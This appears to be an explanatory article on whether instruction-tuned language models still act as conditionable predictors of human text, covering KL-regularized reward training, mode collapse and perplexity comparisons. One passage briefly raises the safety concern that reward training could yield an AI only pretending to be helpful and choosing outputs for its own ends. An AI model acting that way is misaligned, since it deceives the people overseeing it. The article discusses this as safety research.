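# Measuring how conditionable a post-trained language model remains

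## What it means for a tuned model to remain a predictor

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Its developers ran it over an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and adjusted it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A base model therefore estimates how likely any piece of text is and, more importantly here, how that text would continue.

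A language model gives each possible next token a conditional probability, written P(next token | context), which is the probability of that token given the context. A prompt sets the context, so the continuation depends on it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture from the online textbook the RLHF Book, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's large models. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document about office-holders might.

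Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. SFT is still next-token prediction, on a much smaller and more selective body of text. But Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if each prompt has a single target response, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response probability one.

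The other common methods train on judgements of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses as those people would, and training then raises the probability of responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards from a program that checks the output, for instance against the known answer to a mathematics problem. Whatever mix of methods the developer uses, the result is an instruction-tuned model.

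An instruction-tuned model still outputs a probability for every possible next token. In a base model, these probabilities estimate how human text would continue. In a tuned model, they might estimate the same thing under an extra assumption about what kind of text it is. Or they might have become closer to scores, which are high for tokens that training favoured and have no particular relation to how often people would write them.

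### Why the question matters

One approach to AI safety depends heavily on whether a tuned model remains a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work out of very capable models by treating them as predictors and carefully choosing what they predict. In this account, prompting a predictor means conditioning on certain text having appeared in the world and sampling from the worlds in which it did. In one simple example, a model imitates a researcher, and the context implies that the researcher slept well and is in a good mood. Many days of such work would be valuable, and the output would be the kind of thing a human produces. But the safety of the approach depends on knowing which world the model is predicting, and developers can't choose that world through the context if the context no longer affects the output.

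A prompt can only supply observations. A user can type "New York Times" above an article, but that doesn't mean the newspaper published it. The model has to infer who wrote the article, when, and for whom from clues in the text, and post-training could damage this ability while leaving grammar and general knowledge intact.

Simulating people is a more modest goal that also depends on the model being conditionable. A researcher using a model in place of survey respondents needs it to answer like a pensioner in one context and like a student in another. The answers it gives as different pensioners also need to vary roughly as real pensioners' answers do. A model that gives the same answer for everyone is useless for this purpose, even if the answer is sensible.

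### Two authors and a diary

Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of weather diaries by two authors, A and B. Every entry is a single word, "rain" or "dry". Author A writes "rain" with probability 0.8 and author B with probability 0.2, independently each day. We then give a model an unsigned diary.

Before the first entry, the right probability for "rain" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the first entry is "rain", Bayes' rule multiplies each author's prior probability by the probability that this author would write "rain": 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing by the sum of these gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, so the probability that the next entry is "rain" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second "rain" would raise it to about 0.76, and a "dry" instead would return it to 0.5. It can never exceed 0.8, because even A writes "dry" one day in five.

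A model is conditionable if its output probabilities change with the context the way the distribution of human text does. In this small world, a conditionable model should give 0.5 before the first "rain" and 0.68 after it. A model that gives 0.95 both before and after is not updating on the context, even if 0.95 was a sensible default.

Remaining a predictor is easily confused with other properties, especially obedience. A model that always writes "rain" when told to may still fail to shift its probabilities by the right amount after reading one diary entry. In-context steerability, the ability to override prior tendencies using information in the prompt, is a related property. Dierking and colleagues test it with explicit instructions to adopt a perspective, and they distinguish it from default collapse, which is concentration on one perspective when the prompt asks for none in particular.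 They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Neither property implies the other. A model whose default has collapsed can still be steerable, for example if it gives "rain" a probability of 0.95 in an unsigned diary but only 0.2 when B's name appears at the top.

Randomness is also distinct from responsiveness to context. Anyone running a model can raise its sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities after the model has computed them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 turns 0.95 into about 0.73, but a model that assigned 0.95 both before and after the first diary entry will now assign 0.73 both times. A model that always assigns 0.5 to each word is as random as a two-word diary allows and just as unresponsive to the entries.

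Knowledge is also not enough for a model to remain a predictor. A model could explain that the diary is probably A's, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still assign a probability of 0.95 to "rain" when it writes the next entry.

A model can be calibrated without being conditionable. It is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that events it gives a probability of 0.7 occur about 70% of the time. In the diary corpus, the model that always gives "rain" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all entries are "rain", but it ignores the evidence about the author. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which compares base, instruction-tuned and specially trained models, therefore scores steerability and calibration separately.

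### What reward training aims at

When reinforcement learning maximizes only a reward, nothing in the objective favors keeping a distribution over responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one response has the highest reward, the best policy puts all its probability on that response. This would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them scores the same, including putting it all on one.

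Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p₀(y) for the base model's probability of response y to some fixed prompt, and p(y) for the tuned model's. Then KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log [p(y) / p₀(y)] over responses drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and never negative. With r(y) for the reward, training seeks the p that maximises

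E_p[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here β is the reward weight: a larger β means more pressure from the reward and a weaker hold by the base model. (Many papers put β in front of the penalty, which makes their β the inverse of this one. The figures below follow the convention used here.)

The solution takes only a few lines. Collect both terms inside one average, and the objective becomes −1/β times the average under p of

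log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(β r(y)))].

The expression under p(y) would be a probability distribution if it added to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z.

The objective is now (1/β) [log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)]. The log Z term does not depend on p, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*, which is the base probability multiplied by exp(β × reward) and renormalised.

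Suppose the base model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and the 60% answer has a reward 0.5 higher. At β = 1, tuning multiplies that answer's odds of 1.5 by e^0.5, about 1.65, which raises its probability to about 71%. At β = 10 the factor is e^5, about 148, and the probability rises to 99.6%. If the reward had favoured the 40% answer instead, that answer would have risen to about 52% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. The base model's probabilities therefore still affect the result when β is low, but have almost no effect when it is high.

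Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(β × reward) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. In their appendix's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 10, it is conditioned on ten independent judges all approving the text. In the diaries, a single "rain" favours author A by a factor of 4, so the factor of 148 in the example above is equivalent to between three and four "rain" entries in a row.

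### A predictor conditioned on high reward?

If the optimum of reward training is a posterior, an instruction-tuned model may still be a predictor of how text would continue, given that the text is the kind raters reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF version of this claim the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and judge it plausible but uncertain.

Others have reached similar views without the algebra. Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an early OpenAI assistant model, text-davinci-002, that confidently equivocated when asked whether bugs are real. Hardly anybody would write such an answer, but a large amount of polite, neutral fine-tuning text is evidence for a world where people write like that, and in that world the answer is quite likely. Jozdien adds that heavy fine-tuning narrows the model's distribution over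 worlds as well as shifting it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a "persona selection model" in which pre-training produces a predictor able to simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

Low variation in a tuned model's outputs is often cited as evidence that it is no longer a predictor, but it doesn't show this by itself, because strong evidence also narrows a predictor's posterior. After ten "rain" entries in a row, author A is more than a million times as likely as author B, so a perfect predictor gives B almost no weight.

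In the diary example, a model certain that A is the author would still give "rain" a probability of only 0.8, so certainty about the author cannot by itself explain a tuned model that gives it 0.95. Either training has conditioned on the word itself, because raters like rain, or it has in effect produced an author who never appeared in the corpus. Someone who holds that the tuned model is still a predictor can accept either explanation. But if the reward can be chosen freely, the formula for the optimum can reproduce any distribution that gives every response some probability, by setting the reward to 1/β times the log of the ratio between tuned and base probabilities. The claim "It is a predictor conditioned on something" is then true of nearly every model.

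The claim that a tuned model is still a predictor, now conditioned on high reward, becomes testable once the reward is fixed independently of the outputs it has to explain. If raters favour "rain" by the same margin in every context, and training has moved the opening prediction from 0.5 to 0.95, the odds have grown by a factor of 19. The same factor raises the prediction after one "rain" from 0.68 to about 0.976, and the prediction for a diary with B's name on it from the base model's 0.2 to about 0.83. The tuned model should therefore still respond to context, but from a higher starting point. Narrow predictions are compatible with the claim, but a model that stays at 0.95 in every context is not, unless the reward happens to vary with context in just the way needed to cancel the evidence. Detecting the difference between 0.95 and 0.976 in sampled text takes several hundred samples per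 condition, whereas the model's token probabilities show it directly.

### When the target has already collapsed

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) examines what the model would look like if training reached the optimum exactly. The paper compares two responses by taking the ratio of their probabilities, which cancels the normalizing constant Z. The log ratio at the optimum equals the log ratio in the base model plus β times the difference in reward.

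If the base model gives two responses equal probability, a small difference in reward makes their probabilities enormously different after tuning. With a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1000 here), which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response e^100 times as likely, a factor above 10^43. If two responses have equal rewards, as all correct answers do in RLVR, the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly what it was in the base model at every β, so a correct answer that was fifteen times rarer than another remains fifteen times rarer.

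When rewards and base probabilities both differ, the reward weight β determines which response becomes more probable. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a response with reward 0.75 had a base log-probability of about −4.05, and a response with reward 1.0 had about −5.95. The two should be equally probable at β = 1.90 / 0.25, or 7.6, and the preference did switch between β = 6.7 and β = 10. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correctly optimising the usual objective causes the loss of diversity, and they propose altering the reward to prevent it.

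The equal-reward case hardly damages the conditioned-predictor argument. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability, which makes sense for someone searching for unusual proofs or molecules. But a predictor conditioned only on an answer being correct should keep the correct answers in their original proportions, as the optimum does.

The unequal-reward case is more serious. A difference of a tenth of a point from a reward model may be noise, or it may reflect a slight majority among annotators, a concern Dierking and colleagues raise. With a β of 1000, that difference counts as evidence at odds of 10^43 to one. The result is still formally a posterior, so the defender can still call the model "conditioned". But nobody has evidence that strong about which of two reasonable answers is better, and the resulting distribution need not resemble that of any real group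 of writers, so the term loses most of what made it attractive.

Papers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse, partly because they mean different things by "collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, the optimal tuned model does too, and so cannot become deterministic. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak, because a probability of one in 10^43 would satisfy it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward itself. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, and it needs careful tuning to counteract it enough. This second account is more useful to anyone who cares how probable outputs are relative to each other, and not just whether they remain possible.

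### Whether training arrives at the optimum

All of this concerns the distribution that training aims at, which actual training may not reach. In many cases the KL penalty that the formula assumes is also missing. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice favours a small fixed penalty, and many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective ties the solution to the base model. Stopping training early keeps the model close to the base model, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this matters about as much in practice as an explicit penalty, but they do not think that Korbak and colleagues' theorem covers early stopping.

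The conditioning account should fit RLVR best, because the condition is simply that the answer is correct. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that as β goes to infinity, the optimum for a pass/fail reward approaches the base model conditioned on passing. He calls this the filtered model, and it can be sampled by running the base model repeatedly and discarding every failure. Of all distributions that always pass, it is the closest to the base model.

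Dymetman gives two reasons why training tends to miss the filtered model. First, the network may be unable to represent it. Conditioning on a property of the whole text requires the right adjustment at every branching point, whereas memorising one correct answer requires only a high probability for each token in a single sequence. As β rises, a small advantage in pass rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training converges on a few memorised answers. Second, gradient-based training follows a path that may not end at the best distribution the network can represent. Dymetman reports that even a model able to represent the filtered distribution exactly can collapse when β is large.

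Dymetman's toy example is small enough to compute exactly. There are three possible tokens and sequences of length three, 27 in all, and a sequence passes if its first token equals its last. Nine sequences pass, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. When choosing the last token, the tuned model can see only the middle one. At β = 5 it has 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 10 it has 97% on just one sequence. Entropy, a measure of spread, falls to about 0.04 at the highest β, while the filtered model's is about 2.0. In total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, the tuned model ends up about 0.67 from the filtered model. Its restricted view doesn't fully explain this gap, because another model with the same restriction is only about 0.37 away. Dymetman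 offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction with an illustration, and no theorem guarantees that large networks behave this way. The example does show that a trained model can be far from the posterior even when the optimum is that posterior.

Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same tension earlier. After reinforcement learning, models often get stuck on one successful way of responding and neglect others that are equally good, which should not happen at the Bayesian optimum. They attribute this to the direction of the divergence. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things nobody would. Reward training penalises the model for writing things people would not approve of, but penalises it little for leaving out things they would approve of. They add that some narrowing might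 be good for safety, since a predictor of humans should not produce text that no human would write.

### Conditioned predictions and biased ones

Participants in online discussions of alignment have distinguished between changing a model's context and fine-tuning the model. If the training objective remains prediction and the developer changes only the context, the outputs are still estimates of what would follow, and training penalises any systematic error in them. Such a model will write dishonest text when the context implies a dishonest author, and a different context will remove the dishonesty. Fine-tuning towards favoured outputs, however, may give the weights a bias that persists across contexts, and the output probabilities are no longer best estimates of frequencies. If that bias amounts to an unwanted goal, there may be no prompt that removes it.

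Sceptics in the same discussions found this close to magical thinking. They asked why predicting human demonstrators should lack a safety property that predicting internet text has, and they objected that nobody knows what either sort of model computes internally, only what it was trained to do. The first objection seems right as far as it goes. SFT on varied human demonstrations is prediction by any reasonable standard, so it belongs on the same side of the line as pre-training. The line is better drawn between objectives that penalise wrong probabilities and objectives that penalise only unwelcome outputs. A prediction loss is higher on average if the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.95 when the right figure is 0.68. A reward that favours "rain" doesn't penalise this error, though the KL penalty may do so in part.

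The second complaint limits what any measurement of this kind can show. Hubinger and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning could repurpose the machinery the base model used to predict goal-directed people, so that the model uses it to choose what to write. They also note that a reward for helpfulness fits several conditions equally well, including "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Output probabilities can establish whether a model behaves as a conditionable predictor would, but they may not distinguish between these cases.

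### What a test can check

Even that has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the model that always predicts 0.5 matches the diary-writing population exactly but doesn't adjust its prediction to the text it is given. Each existing measure assesses a different part. Perplexity, in the first row below, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, and lower is better.

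| Kind of measure | What it checks | In the diary example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | Whether the model gives high probability to what people actually wrote | On the first entry the best possible score is 2.0; a model fixed at 0.95 scores about 4.6 |
| Match to population opinion | Whether the spread of answers fits the spread among people when the context names nobody | 50/50 is right; 95/5 is off by a total variation distance of 0.45 |
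| Sampling against describing | Whether token probabilities, repeated samples and a written description give the same distribution | A model may state that half of all diaries open with "rain" and open 95 in 100 that way |
| Updating on examples and stated perspectives | Whether evidence in the prompt moves the probabilities, and by the right amount | From 0.5 to 0.68 after one "rain"; to 0.2 when the prompt asks for B's point of view |
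| Response to author, date and genre | Whether clues about where a text comes from change the prediction with no instruction to do so | A's name on the cover gives 0.8, B's gives 0.2 |
| Variety of outputs | How many different valid outputs turn up in a fixed number of samples | Ten fresh opening entries almost always include both words at 0.5; at 0.95 all ten are "rain" about 60% of the time |

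## Perplexity on human text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody has already written. A tester feeds the text to the model and records, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens y₁, …, y_T that follows a context c,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Multiplying these gives 1/256, the probability of the whole text. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model that guessed evenly among four tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 4.

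Perplexity is the most direct test of a predictor, because pre-training minimises its logarithm, called the loss or cross-entropy. Measuring it tests a tuned model on the task its base model learned, without survey questions, judges or instructions. On average, the loss equals the entropy of human text (how unpredictable people's writing is) plus KL(human ‖ model), which measures how far the model's predictions are from human writing. Only the true probabilities minimise the average loss, so overconfident and underconfident predictions both raise it. A single score is hard to interpret because the entropy is unknown. But when two models score the same text, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their log perplexities estimates the difference between their KL terms.

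Developers already track base models this way. Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared metric for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published scores for OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026) write in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that those scores cover the base versions of 13 models, on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Anthropic then published its own loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. So these figures don't measure how post-training affects prediction, which would require scoring the same text with a base model and its tuned version.

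Perplexity also depends on everything else a predictor does besides conditioning. In the corpus of weather diaries, a model that infers the author from earlier entries can reach a perplexity of about 1.65 per entry in a long diary, against 2.0 for a model fixed at 0.5 and 4.6 for one fixed at 0.95. Losing the ability to learn from the diary therefore raises perplexity much less than becoming overconfident does, and we can't tell from a rise in perplexity which of them happened.

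### Before and after tuning

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early, broad comparison of base and tuned models. It covers two base model families, Llama 2 and OLMo, and three tuned descendants that it groups under RLHF: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (also built on Llama 2) and a tuned OLMo. The nine test corpora included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, and news stories and papers that appeared after the models were built. One corpus held instruction data, and three held conversations with chat assistants.

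The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models throughout. This is unsurprising for web pages, since nobody tuned the models to write them. But the tuned models also predicted the conversations in the chat data worse. If a tuned model were simply its base model conditioned on "this is a conversation with a good assistant", it should predict such conversations at least as well as the base model does. The result is evidence against this simplest version of the conditioning view, though these conversations are not the ones that the model's own raters rewarded.

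Li and colleagues then asked whether tuning had only hidden the old ability. They trained both the base and tuned models further on the training portion of each corpus and measured them again. The tuned models still did worse than the base models, even on the chat data. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovery is not trivial. The experiment doesn't support a stronger claim, because longer training might have closed the gap.

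Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web text, papers, code, books and encyclopedia articles. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.86 and its chat version 13.91, which means the chat version gave a typical word about 29% less probability. OLMo 2 7B went from 9.80 to 12.76 after DPO. Moving from the 7B to the 13B base model lowered perplexity by only about one point in each family, so tuning raised perplexity by roughly three to four times as much as nearly doubling the model's size lowered it.

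Averaging perplexity over a corpus hides differences between contexts, though. Tjuatja and Neubig group words by their context and by the probabilities two models give them, to find where one model does better. In some contexts typical of conversation, the chat models predicted human text better than their base models did. Tuning moved probability towards one kind of text at the expense of many others, which is at least partly what conditioning would do.

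A much larger comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026), uses transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another key if it isn't. The model reads the transcript and predicts each key press. Its score is the average negative log-probability of people's actual responses, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

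Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions did in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models and 0.14 over reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but in successive generations of Qwen the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that its developers fine-tuned on data from such experiments. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. So training after pre-training doesn't have to damage prediction, at least when the model is trained on what people actually do.

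### Text that the model writes itself

The same measurement works on a model's own output. Li and colleagues had each model continue a variety of texts and recorded the probability it gave to its most likely next token. The average was nearly 0.9 for tuned models on their own output, compared with well below 0.7 for base models on both their own output and human text.

Li and colleagues counted how many tokens in the vocabulary received a probability above one in 100 million. Tuned models gave slightly more tokens a probability above this threshold than base models did on human text, and far fewer on their own text. Once a tuned model starts writing, it seems to stay with text whose next token it can predict with high confidence.

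To examine this region, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. They set that share to 0.9 for tuned models and 0.7 for base models so that both produced a similar proportion of unique short phrases. On average, the most common ten-token sequence still appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt.

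They then aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use for protein and DNA sequences, and found what they call "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that recur at the same aligned position in at least 20 of the 100 answers. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the tuned model repeated several long passages word for word and in the same order across answers, with varied text between them. The base model's answers to the same kind of prompt had no such shared sequence of passages.

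Li and colleagues suggest that these spans serve as a plan. A model writing a long, coherent answer benefits from having its later text roughly determined in advance, whereas a predictor of other people's documents has to allow for all their possible endings. They argue that some trade-off between acting and predicting is unavoidable for a network of fixed capacity. The argument shows why a model should be able to predict its own text as it writes, but not why it must become worse at predicting other people's text, because a network could in principle treat the two situations differently. Their measurements suggest that tuned networks already do so to some extent, since confidence rises sharply only on the model's own text.

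*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds a matching shift in generated text. When base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings, the tuned models' continuations share less verbatim wording with a large index of human text than the base models' do.

### Predicting the human side of a conversation

Most of these comparisons use documents or old models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tests how well newer models predict what a person in a conversation would write next. It treats a base model as a mixture over possible authors that the context narrows down, much as the diary example does. Real human replies should have about the same perplexity under such a predictor as its own samples, because both would come from the same distribution.

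The test covers five English corpora. Reddit threads provide open conversation between people. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat record real users talking to chatbots. MultiWOZ contains people booking restaurants and hotels, and DialOp has pairs of people planning a trip. For each context, the model wrote eight possible replies. Kang and colleagues also calculated its perplexity on the reply that the person really gave and on one of the model's own replies. The figures for Reddit, with the base model's score on the left of each arrow and the tuned model's on the right, are:

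| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on own replies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

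Perplexity on human replies rose after tuning for all six of these pairs on all five corpora, but the size of the rise varied widely. On MultiWOZ, Mistral went from 4.9 to 5.1 and Qwen3-14B from 5.0 to 72.2. Either the developers' tuning recipes differ greatly in how much they worsen prediction, or something in the set-up penalises some tuned models more than others.

On Reddit, the base models' perplexity on their own replies was 1.2 to 1.6 times their perplexity on human replies, and on WildChat the ratio reached 2.5, so Kang and colleagues are generous in describing these models as near parity. Parity is also a weak test because a model can reach it by accident. On Reddit, the tuned Mistral has a perplexity of 13.4 on human replies and 10.4 on its own, compared with 10.7 and 17.2 for its base model. The tuned model is closer to parity but predicts human replies worse. Perplexity on human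 replies is therefore the more reliable measure, and the comparison with the model's own text is mainly useful for detecting when a model has become far too confident.

The last column of the table shows the MAUVE score, which compares two collections of text. Another model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into bins, which gives one histogram for the human replies and one for the model's. MAUVE then blends the two histograms in every proportion and calculates the KL divergence of each from the blend. One divergence grows when the model leaves out things people write, and the other grows when the model writes things people rarely write. MAUVE transforms the divergences so that large ones become small values, then plots them against each other. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a score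 of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable.

The base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored from 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, while their tuned versions scored from 0.50 to 0.90. Base models scored lower on the two task-oriented corpora, at about 0.67 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.56 to 0.64 on DialOp. On MultiWOZ, the tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored slightly higher than its base model, at 0.75 against 0.71.

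However, MAUVE is a weak measure of conditioning, because Kang and colleagues embed only the replies and pool them over all contexts. Randomly shuffling the human replies among the conversations would still give a perfect score, but perplexity would rise because each reply would be improbable in its new conversation. This difference may be why the two measures disagree about tuned models. On WildChat, the tuned Mistral has the lowest perplexity of the tuned models, 4.1, but a MAUVE of only 0.62, whereas the tuned Qwen3-14B has a perplexity of 6.4 and a MAUVE of 0.87.

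Kang and colleagues also compared the dialogue acts in human and simulated conversations. On MultiWOZ, a classifier labelled each turn with acts such as "inform", "request" or "thank", and they measured the difference in how often sequences of acts occurred using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. For sequences of three turns, tuning increased the distance from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.346 to 0.407 for Llama, but reduced it slightly for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.325 to 0.321, and for Qwen2.5-7B. For single turns, the tuned version was closer to people in three of the six pairs, including Qwen2.5-14B, whose distance fell from 0.175 to 0.119. Yet that model's perplexity on the same corpus quadrupled, from 5.1 to 20.1. A tuned model can apparently produce a similar mix of dialogue acts to people while giving very little probability to the words people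 use.

The trip-planning conversations show a clearer failure. Each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences. In one conversation, the other person began by asking how the traveller was. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model replied that it was good and immediately requested COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An automatic annotator counted an average of 0.9 preferences per turn for human users, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for tuned models. Kang and colleagues caution that tuned models repeat the wording of their list, which makes their preferences easier to detect and inflates the count.

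The tuned models' replies were also less varied. By one measure of how many distinct meanings a set of samples contains, eight Reddit replies from a base model amounted to 6.2 to 6.5 different ones, and eight from a tuned model to between 3.3 and 5.1. The same measure fell after tuning in every pair on every corpus. (Kang and colleagues also try "tandem" models, in which a tuned model chooses among replies that a base model wrote.)

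### Prompts, old text and tokenizers

Some of these gaps could come from how researchers ran the test. Developers tune assistants on conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins. If a tester leaves the markers out, the tuned model gets a format that was rare in its tuning data. If the tester includes them, a sloppy human comment appears where the assistant's answer should be, and its low probability is partly correct because assistants rarely write that way. Kang and colleagues gave base models a bare transcript ending with the person's name but told tuned models to continue the conversation as the user, so their comparison changed the prompt as well as the model.

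A formatting mismatch can greatly increase perplexity on short replies. Suppose a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a marker at the start of the reply, so the first real word gets a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. In a reply of 20 tokens, this one token multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5. Models that normally write out their reasoning before answering may be especially affected, which could account for part of the very high Qwen3 scores. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. The remedy is to score the tuned model in several formats and report all the results. Binz and colleagues tried different prompt formats and the gap remained, so formatting is unlikely to explain all of it.

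A model may also have memorised parts of the text it saw during pre-training, in which case its score on that text reflects memory as well as prediction. This doesn't automatically favour the base model or its tuned version, since both saw the same pre-training text, but it exaggerates the gap between them if tuning erases memorised passages. Li and colleagues guarded against this with their newer news stories and papers, where the gap persisted. Ivanov likewise uses only text from after every model's knowledge cutoff to compare the base versions of 19 reasoning models.

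Perplexity scores are hard to compare between model families because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. The text in the example at the start of this section had a probability of 1/256 and four tokens, which gives a perplexity of 4. If a tokenizer cut it into two tokens and the total probability stayed the same, the perplexity would be 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Tjuatja and Neubig avoid the problem by multiplying the token probabilities within each word and averaging over words. The problem mostly disappears within a matched pair, because tuning rarely changes the tokenizer. But Kang and colleagues' per-token figures do not establish that one family's base model predicts people better than another's.

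### Overconfidence or lost knowledge

Perplexity also rises if a tuned model has kept all of its base model's information about which words are likely but assigns too much probability to the top ones. For example, if people use three possible next words with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 2.45. Its probabilities can be sharpened by raising each to the power 1/τ, where τ is the sampling temperature, and rescaling them to add up to one. At τ = 1/3, they become about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, and the perplexity rises to 3.61.

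Sharpening a correct distribution always raises the loss, unless its words are all equally likely, because only the true probabilities minimise the loss. It never changes the ranking of the words by probability, since raising numbers to a positive power keeps the larger ones larger.

A simple check is to pick the temperature that gives the tuned model its lowest loss on one sample of human text, then measure perplexity on another sample at that temperature. In the example, a temperature of 3 undoes the sharpening exactly, and perplexity returns to 2.45. A model that swaps the probabilities of the two rarer words, 0.1 and 0.3, has a perplexity of 3.06, and the best possible temperature lowers it only to about 2.86. The base model's temperature should be chosen the same way, so that both models are compared at their best temperature.

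The part of the gap that disappears after fitting a single temperature was miscalibration. The rest is an upper limit on lost knowledge, because it may also include distortions that a single temperature cannot correct. One is sharpening that varies from place to place, as Li and colleagues' results suggest it does. Another is a preference for certain words, which reward training can make strong enough to reverse the order of two responses even when the base model's knowledge survives.

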